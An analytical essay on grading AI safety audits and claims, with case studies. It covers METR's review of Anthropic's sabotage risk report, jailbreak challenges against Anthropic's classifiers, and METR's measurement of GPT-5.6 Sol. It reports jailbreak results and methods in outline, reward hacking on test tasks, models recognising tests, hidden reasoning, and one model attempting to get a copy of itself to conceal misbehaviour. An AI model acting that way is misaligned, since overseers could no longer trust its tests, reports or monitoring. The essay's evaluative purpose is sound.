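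A system made of safe parts can also be unsafe. A model that refuses a harmful request in one conversation might still help with it in another, or when a program has it carry out a long series of steps. An auditor who tests only the model might instead overestimate the risk, because strong controls may keep the risk low even when the model has worrying abilities.

A company may protect its public service well but leave its model weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, on poorly guarded internal servers. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model without the filters that the auditor praised. At least two leading AI companies have already had research stolen, and Brundage and colleagues suspect many more cases.

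They therefore want auditors to examine the whole company, including its computing hardware and how it makes decisions. For example, if a company owns enough chips for ten large training runs but can account for only eight, either it keeps poor records or it has trained something the auditor hasn't seen.

Even when an audit covers the whole company, settings can change the week after it. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose that every finding state the conditions under which it holds and lapse automatically when they no longer do. Auditors would examine slow-changing matters such as governance once or twice a year, review each new release or serious incident, and use software to monitor the fastest-changing settings.

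This improves on the British rules for marked drones, which let the designer decide whether a change is big enough to need a new certificate. But someone still has to set which changes the monitoring software counts. If every new instruction to the model cancels the audit, a company that adjusts its product weekly will never have a valid one. But a company could loosen a filter by half a percentage point at a time and never trigger a review if small changes don't count. Limiting the total change since the last audit would probably work better than limiting each change.

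### METR's review of a sabotage report

In October 2025, METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, reviewed the argument in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025). Brundage and colleagues count this review among the first level 1 audits. The report covers the risk that Anthropic's models Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 would commit sabotage, for example by poisoning the training data of a later model. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues concluded that there was a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk of the models acting on their own in ways that contributed substantially to a later catastrophe.

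Anthropic's general case was that Opus 4 was unreliable at complex tasks needing more than tens of minutes of independent work, couldn't reliably hide its reasoning during such tasks, and was unlikely to have dangerous goals that persisted across conversations. Anthropic then went through nine ways sabotage might happen and argued that each added little risk.

The review took about ten weeks. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic gave METR the unredacted report, a draft of its own internal review, sample data from its tests of the models' behaviour, and internal evidence of Opus 4's capabilities. It also answered a checklist of assumptions, such as whether it had trained the model to perform worse at certain dangerous tasks, and later gave further details in writing and on calls.

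The checklist led to the most useful result. A model's chain of thought is the reasoning it writes out before it answers, and Anthropic's monitoring partly relied on reading it. If training punishes a model for writing down bad intentions, the model may learn to keep the intentions and stop writing them down. Anthropic first answered that training had put negligible pressure of this kind on the chain of thought. When METR asked for details, Anthropic rechecked, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. This seems to have been an honest error, which the company hadn't caught by itself, and a level 1 audit is meant to find such errors.

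METR graded 16 claims in the report on analytical rigour, on the adequacy of the information, and on whether it agreed. Counting its entries gives this:

| | No significant issue | Significant issue, conclusion stands | Issue serious enough to reject the conclusion | Not applicable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Analytical rigour** | 13 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| **Adequacy of information** | 12 | 3 | 0 | 1 |

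The review agreed with 14 of the claims, mostly agreed with the other two, and accepted the overall conclusion that the risk was low. An earlier draft had listed 6 significant and 17 minor issues. The final version listed 3 significant and 9 minor ones, some of them new, because Anthropic had dealt with many of the earlier objections.

Two of the three significant issues concerned what Opus 4 might do without revealing it in its written reasoning. It might hide bad goals by something like instinct. It might also recognise when it was being tested and behave well for that reason, which would weaken the tests Anthropic relied on. The third issue was that Anthropic hadn't explained how it judged the difficulty of certain kinds of sabotage, such as poisoning training data. That difficulty depends on Anthropic's own precautions, and without any, even a fairly weak model might manage such sabotage.

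METR came close to giving two grades by rating rigour and information separately from agreement. For instance, it agreed that poisoning of training data added little risk but marked the information behind that claim as inadequate in one significant respect, which a single score would have hidden. But the grades aren't fully separate, because a claim gets the worst mark for rigour or information only if the problem makes METR reject the conclusion. If METR believes a claim for its own reasons, such as experience with earlier models, the claim can't get the worst mark however poorly Anthropic supports it. METR could avoid this by grading the evidence as if its reviewers knew nothing else about the model.

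Almost all the evidence also came from Anthropic. METR had wanted to interview employees who hadn't seen the company's checklist answers, to see whether their accounts matched. Anthropic asked for volunteers on its internal chat system, but by the time of publication METR had interviewed only one person, who didn't substantially contradict the answers. METR couldn't verify Anthropic's estimates of how much computing power had gone into successive models. Anthropic had the right to review the text before publication, to protect confidential information, but made no changes. METR assumed that Anthropic was answering in good faith, and a company that set out to game such a review could probably do it.

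The review doesn't fit neatly into level 1, either. Brundage and colleagues describe private tests of the model as typical of that level, whereas METR mostly examined an argument and drew on measurements it had made for other purposes. METR also read an unredacted report that works much like a safety case, and Brundage and colleagues list unredacted safety cases under level 2. METR therefore had documents of level 2 quality but relied on the company's word to the extent typical of level 1. "Level 1" is a fair summary of the whole review, though readers would have to go through the review to learn which claims METR had checked.

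### How far the schedule held

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues wrote that auditors could already work at level 1. They expected level 2 to become practical in early to mid 2026, if people invested in standard methods and ways to protect trade secrets. They thought level 3 might follow in early 2027 and level 4 in late 2027, but only if large investments started soon.

Outside reviews did become more regular. In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report on a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6. It read five passages that the public can't see and got answers to more than two dozen questions. In May, METR (2026) published a review of Anthropic's argument about the risk from models that automate AI research. Both times, METR reviewed Anthropic's arguments. A level 2 auditor would also repeat some of the company's tests and confirm that the audited model is the one customers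 use.

A pilot with several companies made progress on independence. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), the companies had no right to approve the report on the industry as a whole. METR calls this a meaningful improvement on earlier arrangements, but warns that the pilot "was not designed to provide robust accountability".

The date for level 2 therefore looks optimistic, at least for routine audits. Level 2 also requires accredited auditors, and an accrediting body would have to be set up first. If level 2 is delayed by a year, level 3 in early 2027 is hard to believe, since it needs several accredited auditors working inside a company for years.

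### Scores that average promises and proof

The organisation SaferAI took a different approach, which needs no access at all. It scored the published safety policies of twelve AI companies, often called frontier safety frameworks, in which a company says how it will identify and control catastrophic risks. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, SaferAI uses 65 weighted criteria, adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic got the highest score, 34%, and Cohere the lowest, 8%. The criteria fall into four groups:

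| Group | Median of the twelve | A company copying the best practice on every criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Risk governance | 20% | 75% |
| Risk treatment | 21% | 54% |
| Risk identification | 16% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | 39% |
| **Overall** | **18%** | **54%** |

The four figures in the last column average 53.75%, so each group seems to count for 25%. SaferAI weights the criteria within each group. When it grades the processes a company would use to show that an advanced model is safe, it gives 40% of the marks for evidence that those processes are sufficient.

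A company with no evidence at all can therefore still score 60%. A company that describes its processes perfectly but offers no evidence that they would work gets 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 0 = 60%, while one that scores 50% on both axes gets 50%. Under the minimum rule, the first company would get zero and the second would still get 50%, so the order reverses. Anyone who thinks an unproven safety process deserves no credit should prefer the second ranking.

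The minimum rule is less helpful when applied to the scores as a whole. If the weakest group of criteria sets the score, the imaginary company with the best practice on every criterion falls from 54% to 39%. Anthropic falls from 34% to below 25%, because every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it will accept. If the lowest single criterion sets the score, most of the other companies would get zero, whether they had one gap or fifty. Seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audit, and at least as many scored zero on having an executive in charge of risk, where Anthropic scored 75%.

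The minimum rule makes sense for a claim and its evidence, because a claim should be trusted only as far as the evidence supports it. But an internal audit department and a definition of acceptable risk are separate measures, and a company can benefit from one without the other. JARUS's method for drones takes the lower grade within each measure and then adds up the credits of different measures. SaferAI could similarly take the lower of "plan" and "proof" for each process and average across the processes.

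This would still grade only documents. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* acknowledges that written commitments may not reflect what companies do, and that it assesses whether a commitment is present, not how good it is. Even the marks for evidence depend on what a company has written about its evidence. A company would score badly if its policy were vague, even if its safeguards were excellent, and could score well for a strong policy that its staff ignored. The policies are still worth grading because some laws now hold companies to them. California can fine a company up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, so vague wording protects the company from fines.

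For each of the 780 combinations of company and criterion, SaferAI also publishes the score, the quotation it relied on, its reasons and a suggested improvement, which makes its judgement easy to check. Readers who disagree with the weights can recalculate the scores using their own, which they can't do with an audit level alone.

### A rating that the weakest stage decides

Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University apply the minimum rule to single AI systems, not whole companies. Their paper *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* describes a prototype in which an assessor interviews everyone involved with a system, from executives to the people it affects, and examines its data, models and test results. The assessor then rates each stage of the system's life, from the first decision about its purpose to monitoring after launch. The lowest-rated stage sets the rating of the whole system.

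Using the lowest stage rating as the overall rating is easier to defend than taking the minimum of 65 criteria in a policy, because the stages depend on each other. The prototype was tried on a public agency's tool for allocating housing assistance. If nobody monitors such a tool after launch, families could lose help for months after the housing market changes, even if the data is good and the model is well tested. But the overall rating doesn't show whether a system has one weak stage or is weak throughout, so the report with the separate ratings and recommendations is more useful to the agency.

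A stage also gets the lowest rating if the assessor has no access to it. This merges the two grades completely, because a bad stage and an unseen stage get the same rating. The European security scheme of 1991 had the same problem with its level E0. The rule does give companies a strong reason to grant access, because hiding a poor stage gains them nothing. Brundage and colleagues propose a milder version, in which auditors assume the worst only when the company refuses access without adequate justification. Marking the stage "not seen" and withholding an overall rating would put similar pressure on the company without telling the public something the assessor doesn't know.

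The prototype's standard for independence is loose. It defines a third party as someone outside the team that designs, develops and deploys the system, so a colleague from another department could qualify. The ratings also partly reward good practice, on the assumption that it leads to good results. The researchers acknowledge that they haven't tested this assumption. Testing it would take long studies across many fields.

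So far they have tried the method themselves on the housing tool and on a large company's tool for tagging business documents, and have interviewed six experts about it. The trials revealed specific problems with the two systems, which is encouraging, but another team would have to rate the same systems to show whether the ratings depend on who gives them.

### What the law asks of auditors

Legislators have started to require audits or to regulate auditors, but none of the American measures of 2026 seems to specify a level of evidence. Illinois became the first state to require independent audits of large AI developers when Governor JB Pritzker signed its AI safety law on 6 July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). Later that month, DLA Piper (2026) noted that no other AI law in the country had such a requirement, though Virginia had ordered a study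 of the idea.

From January 2028, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires a developer of the largest models to hire an auditor every year if the developer's annual revenue is above $500 million. The details below come from the engrossed text, which predates the final version. The auditor gets all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the company has published, though the company may restrict note-taking or require the auditor to read them on its premises. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other. The company chooses and pays the auditor, but the payment may not depend on the result.

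The auditor must report whether the company has substantially complied with the law, which includes following its own safety framework. The law lists what a framework must cover but lets the company set the thresholds and choose the safeguards. An auditor could therefore find full compliance at a company with a weak framework. The required assessment of internal controls goes a little further, because the auditor must examine whether senior staff have the power to carry out the framework.

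On evidence, the final law calls for audits "consistent with generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. AI auditors have hardly any such standards, whereas financial auditors have had them for decades, including separate rules for limited and reasonable assurance. Brundage and colleagues concede that a level 1 engagement wouldn't count as an audit under some standards in other fields. If a company argued that three weeks of document review was enough and a prosecutor disagreed, little in the law would settle the dispute.

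The auditor must describe the methods used and the kinds of information reviewed, and the company must publish the report, with redactions, within 30 days. A careful reader could work out from the report roughly which of the four levels the audit reached. Stating the level on the first page would be simpler and would take the auditor no extra work.

CIO Dive reports that California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills on AI auditing in September 2026. SB 813 sets out how independent organisations can verify that AI systems comply with state law, and AB 1405 creates a public register of AI auditors. According to the summary in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), from January 2029 only registered auditors may sell or conduct the audits the bill covers. Auditors must give the audited company a report with a signed statement that they followed the law's rules. The summary gives no level of evidence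 that the report must reach.

The final independence rules are weaker than those in an earlier draft, which barred auditors from taking a job with the audited company for 12 months after the audit. The final version bars them from seeking or accepting one only while they are taking part in the audit, so an auditor could apparently start negotiating for a job the day after signing the report. Brundage and colleagues had called for a waiting period in both directions. More rules are likely to follow, and Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told MLex (2026) that 2027 would be "the year of the AI audit".

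The code of practice under the EU's AI Act calls for developers of the riskiest general-purpose models to give outside evaluators free access for testing. According to Fortune, some people read this as implying a need for independent auditors. Free access makes better evidence possible, but it doesn't set a standard for that evidence.

A bill in Congress would set a protection standard but no evidence standard. Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), introduced in July, licensed outside organisations would judge whether the very largest developers reach "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines this as enough mitigation for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. This does test protection, but loosely, because a developer that expects enormous benefits could justify a lot of risk. Each organisation would propose its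 own methods when applying for a licence, and the government would decide whether they were adequate.

The bill does give these organisations a reason to ask for good evidence. The government would have to revoke an organisation's licence if models it had verified turned out to fall short, unless the organisation had reported the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer didn't carry out. An auditor that could lose its licence over one bad approval would probably want more evidence than the company's word.

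## Two grades applied to AI safeguards and test results

An audit level describes how far to trust a report on a whole company, but two grades can also be given to a single claim about a safeguard or a test result. Two such claims have enough published evidence to grade step by step: Anthropic's claim for its filters against chemical and biological weapons requests, and METR's measurement of how long a task OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol can complete. The grades below are this reference's own illustration, and none of the organisations involved has endorsed them.

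### Scales for a misuse filter

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are AI models that read a user's questions to Claude and its answers, and block the exchange if it seems to help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. The "constitution" is a list of permitted and forbidden topics that Anthropic uses to generate the classifiers' training examples. The classifiers are meant to stop jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting a model to answer questions its developer trained it to refuse. A universal jailbreak works on nearly all the questions in a field. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes this kind as the most worrying, because an amateur would need many correct answers to make a weapon and couldn't tell which ones were wrong.

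The claim to grade is how much work a skilled attacker needs to find one technique that gets detailed answers to every test question:

| Grade | Protection: work needed by one attacker | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| **Low** | Under 1 hour | Only the developer has tested this version |
| **Medium** | 1 to 100 hours | Outsiders have attacked this version for at least 1,000 hours in total, but the developer set the rules and marked the results |
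| **High** | More than 100 hours | The same, and a body that the developer can't overrule has run its own tests and published the results |

A hundred hours of effort would deter most people working alone but barely hinder a government laboratory. The claim also needs a limit on false refusals, such as 1% of ordinary traffic, because a filter that refused every request would give complete protection but be useless to ordinary users.

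The drone rules tie their grades for a parachute to a 90% or 99% cut in risk. Nobody can yet do this for a jailbreak filter, because it would require knowing how many people try to get past it, how long they persist and how much the answers help them. Sharma and colleagues offer a rough model in which making a weapon takes a series of steps and the attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each. If the steps are independent, the chance of getting detailed answers at all of ten steps is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. With a universal jailbreak the steps are not independent, since whoever gets one answer can probably get the rest.

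### A prototype, an update and a public challenge

Sharma and colleagues first had outsiders attack a prototype. They invited 405 people through HackerOne, which runs reward programmes for finding security flaws, and offered up to $15,000 for a technique that got the prototype to answer ten forbidden questions. About 183 people actively took part. They spent an estimated 4,720 hours (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417) and submitted 113 reports. No report showed the prototype answering all ten questions with even half the detail that an unprotected model gives, although nine showed it doing so for more than six.

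Taken as a claim that one attacker would need more than 100 hours, this result gets a high grade for protection and a medium grade for evidence. The 183 people spent 4,720 hours in total, or about 26 hours each. Few of them can have tried for 100 hours, and this weakens the evidence. An AI grader marked the answers against a list of expected details, and the most successful reports mainly exploited weaknesses in the marking. The prototype also refused about 44% of the traffic on Anthropic's chat service, so it exceeded the limit on false refusals and Anthropic couldn't have sold it.

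One report did seem to contain answers to everything. The cause was a mistake in how Anthropic connected the filter, which let up to 128 tokens (words or pieces of words) through after the filter flagged an answer. A test of the filter by itself would have missed this mistake.

Sharma and colleagues then trained an updated version. In a sample of 5,000 conversations, it raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or 19 conversations, a difference that could be due to chance. It required 23.7% more computation. The filter reduced the success rate of jailbreak attempts that Anthropic had generated itself from 86% to 4.4%. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the public announcement, describes the update as about as robust as the prototype. So the claimed protection was still high, but the evidence grade dropped to low because the people who had spent 4,720 hours attacking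 the prototype hadn't attacked this version.

From 3 to 10 February 2025, Anthropic let anyone try to make a demonstration system, apparently the updated version, answer eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours and had more than 300,000 exchanges with the system. Nobody got through all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two, one with a universal jailbreak and another with one that Anthropic considered borderline. HackerOne's *How Anthropic's Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* reports prizes of $55,000.

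A week has only about 110 waking hours, so the claim that an attacker needs more than 100 hours no longer looked reliable. The protection grade therefore falls to medium, but the evidence grade rises to medium because a successful attack is good evidence of how strong the filter is. Anthropic points out that the contest was easier than a real attack because participants learned at once whether an answer was good enough, and because Anthropic left the filter unchanged all week instead of fixing weaknesses as people found them, as it normally would.

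### The 2026 successor

Anthropic kept testing the first-generation classifiers and found that they were weak partly because they judged questions and answers separately. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor that judges them together. A check on Claude's internal activity, which takes very little compute, screens all exchanges and passes about 5.5% of them to a stronger classifier. Anthropic estimates that the system adds roughly 1% to the compute used.

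Cunningham and colleagues compare four systems. They call an attack a high-risk vulnerability if it gets a system to answer at least six of the eight test questions with half the detail an unprotected model gives.

| System | Attack attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attacks that answered all eight questions | Share of traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First generation | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 0.073% |
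| One classifier for both sides | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 569,000 | 5 | 0 | 0.036% |
| Final successor | 198,000 | 1 | 0 | 0.050% |

The final system withstood about 1,736 hours of attacks, and the one high-risk vulnerability took 30 hours to find. The refusal figure comes from running the filter in the background on real traffic for a month.

These numbers support a smaller improvement than they first suggest, because the successor faced far fewer attempts than the first generation. If the successor were no better, and the 14 vulnerabilities in the first and last rows had fallen at random across the attempts, it would have had one or none of them about 15% of the time, and none of the four universal jailbreaks about 37% of the time. These estimates are crude, because attempts by the same person aren't independent and the attackers' tasks differed somewhat.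 The successor's design gives a reason to expect it to be better, and it probably is, but the tests alone aren't enough to be sure.

The reported drop in refusals also depends on the baseline. Anthropic's summary reports an 87% drop from the 0.38% in the 2025 paper. The drop from the 0.073% in the table is about a third, and the two intermediate systems refused less than the final one.

There is also a problem with the word "universal". Cunningham and colleagues define it early in the paper as working on a majority of questions in a field, but in their results they reserve it for attacks that answer all eight. An attack that answers six of eight is universal by the first definition, so on that reading somebody beat the successor in 30 hours and its protection grade is medium. On the stricter definition, used in the scale above, the grades have moved like this:

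| Published | Claim | Protection | Evidence | Lower of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | The prototype held for about 4,720 hours | High | Medium | Medium |
| January 2025 | The update is about as strong as the prototype | High | Low | Low |
| February 2025 | The update can hold for days, but not a week | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| January 2026 | The successor held for about 1,736 hours | High | Medium | Medium |

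Under the minimum rule, the update's combined grade rose when a team broke the update. This makes sense because customers previously had only Anthropic's word for the update's strength, and the challenge gave them a tested figure to plan around. The combined grade is less useful for comparing the last two rows, because it hides that the successor's claim is stronger.

### What outside testers found

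The successor would need published results from an independent body to earn a high evidence grade. Two government bodies, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), have tested several versions of the classifiers. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) says that the company gave them models with and without protection, design documents, and the classifiers' scores. The two bodies found universal jailbreaks, one of which led Anthropic to restructure the safeguards completely. They had much better access than the contest participants, but the public account comes from Anthropic and doesn't state how many hours of effort were involved. Cunningham and colleagues also thank both bodies for testing versions of the new system, but don't report separate results for the final one.

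Published results from outside testers mostly compare systems without naming them. UK AISI reported in its December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* that it had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested. An expert took 10 minutes to break one leading system's safeguards against biological misuse, but breaking those of another system, released six months later, took more than seven hours. On the scale above, that moves protection from low to medium. UK AISI expects a novice would need far longer.

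A single grade for a whole model would hide large differences in protection between subjects. In *State of Jailbreaks*, UK AISI researcher Davies (2025) reports that jailbreaking took about five hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful requests. He found that a model's general ability explained only about 10% of the variation in resistance to jailbreaks, and he credits the improvements to engineering effort. A company could therefore publish an accurate high grade for biological weapons while leaving other dangerous subjects almost unguarded.

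For the more recent *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, the nonprofit FAR.AI ran several hundred thousand automated prompts against a range of models and found no universal jailbreak against the two strongest. This doesn't contradict UK AISI's findings, because FAR.AI's program recombined parts of known jailbreaks, while UK AISI's experts could invent new ones. FAR.AI's result is evidence about attackers who rely on existing techniques.

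### A time horizon of 11, 71 or 270 hours

The second claim is about what a model can do. METR's 50% time horizon is the length of task that a model completes half the time, with length measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*, METR gives a model more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day.

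In June 2026, METR (2026) reported that GPT-5.6 Sol had cheated on these tasks at a higher detected rate than any public model it had tested with the same setup. Cheating here means exploiting a bug in the test or using a forbidden strategy, such as digging out hidden code that contained the expected answer. The result depends almost entirely on how METR scores those attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
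|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR considers none of the three a robust measurement. An 11,400-hour task would take one person more than five years of full-time work. That interval is so wide because leaving out attempts that involved cheating removes all the data for several of the long tasks that best distinguish between strong models.

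Someone who quotes only 11.3 hours would rank GPT-5.6 Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, as Transformer notes, while someone who quotes 270 hours would report an enormous improvement. The confidence interval for the usual rule ends at 40 hours, and both of the other estimates lie outside it. The interval covers the uncertainty from having a limited number of tasks, but not the doubt about whether a cheating attempt should count as a failure.

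An evidence grade can include that doubt. For a measurement, the grade would be low if a reasonable change in the scoring could overturn the claim, medium if the claim survives such changes but the developer controls some of the data or the publication, and high if an independent team has also repeated the result. A measurement doesn't prevent harm by itself, so its protection grade has to come from the harm it rules out, as in an inability argument.

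| Claim about GPT-5.6 Sol | Protection if true | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Its time horizon is at least 5 hours | Low, as it rules out no danger | Medium |
| Its time horizon is about 11 hours | Medium, as it suggests limits on long projects | Low |
| It can't fully automate AI research | High, as it rules out that danger | Low |

The evidence is strongest for a lower limit on the model's time horizon, which is the claim that matters least to safety. Counting every detected cheat as a failure is the harshest scoring, so 5 hours is a fairly safe lower limit, provided that METR caught most of the cheating. But a developer who wants to show that a model is too weak to be dangerous needs an upper limit, and the tests don't give a usable one. By contrast, METR's earlier estimate of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's time horizon, 75 to 350 minutes, has an upper limit that can be used in a safety argument.

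METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol couldn't fully automate AI research and didn't reach OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement. It based this on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI abilities, which both suggested that the model wasn't far ahead of its rivals. This is a sensible judgement. The low grade in the table is for readers who haven't seen those scores, and METR, which has, may be entitled to more confidence.

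OpenAI also had the legal right to block conclusions that depended on its confidential information. METR says it changed no conclusions after OpenAI's review, and warns readers against treating the evaluation as "robust formal oversight". The evidence would therefore reach only medium on this scale even if the cheating problem disappeared.

### Models that recognise a test

Unlike a parachute, an AI model may behave better when it recognises that it is being tested. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, trained models not to take covert actions, such as withholding or distorting information that a user needs. The rate of such actions in OpenAI's o3 fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the models often mentioned in their written reasoning that the situation looked like a test. Covert actions became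 rarer when the researchers increased this awareness in the reasoning and more common when they reduced it. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from models recognising tests more often.

The problem hasn't gone away. METR saw "substantial situational awareness" in GPT-5.6 Sol in 2026, including reasoning about the test environment.

Passing a test is weaker evidence of a model's honesty if a deceptive model can recognise the test. Suppose an evaluator thinks a model is equally likely to be honest or deceptive. An honest model always passes, and a deceptive one passes 10% of the time if it doesn't recognise the test. A pass then raises the evaluator's confidence in the model's honesty from 50% to 91%. If a deceptive model recognises the test 80% of the time, and always passes when it does, a pass raises confidence only to 55%, even though the published score is the same.

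Evaluators can report how often the model seems to recognise the test and lower the evidence grade accordingly. They can also look at how the model behaves in ordinary work. OpenAI monitored its staff's use of GPT-5.6 Sol and told METR about incidents, including an attempt to get another copy of the model to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had caught such crude misconduct, because this suggested that OpenAI's monitoring would catch worse. But METR says it might worry more if future models appeared to misbehave much less, since they might have learned to avoid detection. Outsiders would need deep access to the company's systems to tell whether a model was behaving better or hiding its misconduct better.

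The ability to recognize a test matters much less for Anthropic's classifiers. They score text as harmful or harmless, and attackers send the same kind of text in a contest as they do outside one.

### Attackers who learn

Jailbreakers study a filter to find a way through, so the protection it gives can fall even if nobody changes it. In February 2026, UK AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* reported that an automated attack had beaten both OpenAI's input filter for GPT-5 and Anthropic's classifiers, which had been beaten only once in the 3,700 hours of the public challenge.

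How much this should lower the grade depends on the attacker. UK AISI spent months developing the attack, and a researcher at a leading company needed several weeks to reproduce it with the institute's help. The testers' accounts were also exempt from bans, while an ordinary account that set off the filter repeatedly would probably have been closed. UK AISI notes that Anthropic designed the classifiers to resist less skilled attackers with less time. The claim of more than 100 hours may still be fair for a lone attacker starting from nothing, but protection is low against a specialist team with months to work, and the evidence for that is strong because Anthropic confirmed the result.

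A published grade should therefore name the attacker it assumes, including the attacker's skill, time, tools and type of account. It should also expire, and six months seems a reasonable limit given how much the effort needed to break leading systems changed between UK AISI's two tests. The grade should lapse sooner if someone releases a working attack tool, because a technique that took months to invent might then take minutes to use. UK AISI withheld the code and some details for this reason, and both companies developed countermeasures. A developer that changes its filter in this way would have to test it again before claiming the old grade.

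Evidence from use can help between tests. Anthropic could publish how many accounts repeatedly set off the filter and how many jailbreaks it has confirmed. But a filter doesn't record the attacks it misses, which matter most. Checking a random sample of unflagged conversations by another method wouldn't help much. If one conversation in ten million contained a successful attack, a sample of 10,000 would have about a 0.1% chance of including one. An AI developer might learn of a missed attack only when somebody uses the answers, whereas drone operators can count crashes.

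### Safeguards that fail together

Developers usually protect a model in layers. As with a drone's parachute and the roofs below it, multiplying the layers' failure rates overstates the protection if they tend to fail together. Sharma and colleagues measured what each layer added, using a sample of prompts from the attacks on the prototype:

| Protection | Successful attacks |
|---|---|
| None | about 16% |
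| Training the model to refuse | about 14% |
| The same, with a filter on questions | 2% |
| The same, with a filter on answers as well | 0.5% |

Refusal training added little against these attackers, and UK AISI likewise found a model's own refusals much easier to get past than the classifiers. Even the unprotected model gave few useful answers, probably because the attackers had changed the questions to get past the filters. The second filter cut the remaining successes by three quarters, but this benefit was measured only against those attacks. An attacker who looks for a weakness common to both filters could do much better.

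Cunningham and colleagues found that the check on Claude's internal activity agreed with the external classifier less often than two external classifiers agreed with each other. Combining the check and the classifier stopped more attacks than either did alone. This supports giving the second layer some credit. But Anthropic trained both layers on the same kind of examples, so both might miss a dangerous subject if the constitution left it out.

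The safest response is to grade the complete system that attackers face, and to give a layer separate credit only when testers have measured what it adds. A layer that works differently from the others is more likely to deserve that credit. UK AISI recommends monitoring patterns across many exchanges, because an attacker who disguises each request may still behave suspiciously over thousands of them. The 128-token mistake is another reason to test everything together, since the classifier worked but the connection failed.

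### Too few outsiders

Most of the evidence for these grades exists because a developer allowed it. Anthropic ran the contests, and METR needed OpenAI's approval to publish. Researchers who find a flaw without an invitation have fewer options. Gleave writes in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that OpenAI and Anthropic are the only leading developers with any concrete route for reporting jailbreaks. FAR.AI, which Gleave leads, tests models for many developers before release, but companies still dispute how serious its findings are, set their own timetables for fixes and don't promise to act.

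Evidence grades could give developers a reason to accept more outside scrutiny. If a result couldn't be graded above medium while the developer could block its publication, a company that wanted a high grade would have to give up that power. The developer could still remove trade secrets, as long as someone independent decided what counted as one. UK AISI and CAISI show that outsiders can have deep access to a system without publishing how to break it. Their results would be more useful if they regularly published a grade for each named system.

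Claims that a safeguard has failed need evidence grades as well. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the US government applied export controls to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 12 June 2026. Anthropic suspended both models for everyone because it couldn't reliably check users' nationality in real time. In a statement quoted by Willison (2026), Anthropic said the government had given it only verbal evidence of a possible narrow jailbreak, and that other models could already do what the jailbreak allowed. The government lifted the controls on 30 June. It may have had better evidence than it shared, but outsiders couldn't judge from the public evidence whether the suspension was justified.

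### Proposals to grade the evidence

After that dispute, Anthropic published a draft scale for the severity of jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks, saying that no agreed scale existed. SecurityBrief UK explains that a jailbreak counts as severe only if it goes beyond what is widely available or greatly reduces the skill, time or money a harmful task requires. A jailbreak's rating can therefore fall over time. In one example, a jailbreak that found a software flaw before the public knew of it would have greatly helped attackers, but it would not help them now because ordinary scanners find the same flaw. The scale grades the harm a jailbreak could do, and the strength of the evidence that the jailbreak works would need a second grade.

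Other proposals deal with the evidence. MLCommons (2026), an industry group that develops benchmarks, plans a jailbreak test in which outsiders can inspect and rerun every attack. This would let a second team check a developer's result. A fixed public set of attacks would become easier to train against, though MLCommons also plans to update its categories as new attacks appear. UK AISI has developed statistical methods for checking how reliable evaluators are, which would help with automated graders like the ones Anthropic used. Anthropic later found that a corrected grader would have changed 0.26% of all gradings in its public challenge. Only four people passed all eight questions, so even a few wrong marks could have changed the result, and Anthropic therefore regraded the near misses.

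In 2025, McCaslin and colleagues proposed STREAM, a reporting standard that lists what a developer should disclose about chemical and biological tests so that outsiders can judge their rigour. A developer can meet a reporting standard and still have poor evidence, but a reader could at least see that it is poor. More generally, Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 benchmarks in *Measuring what Matters* (2025) and found widespread weaknesses in how well they measure what they claim to measure.

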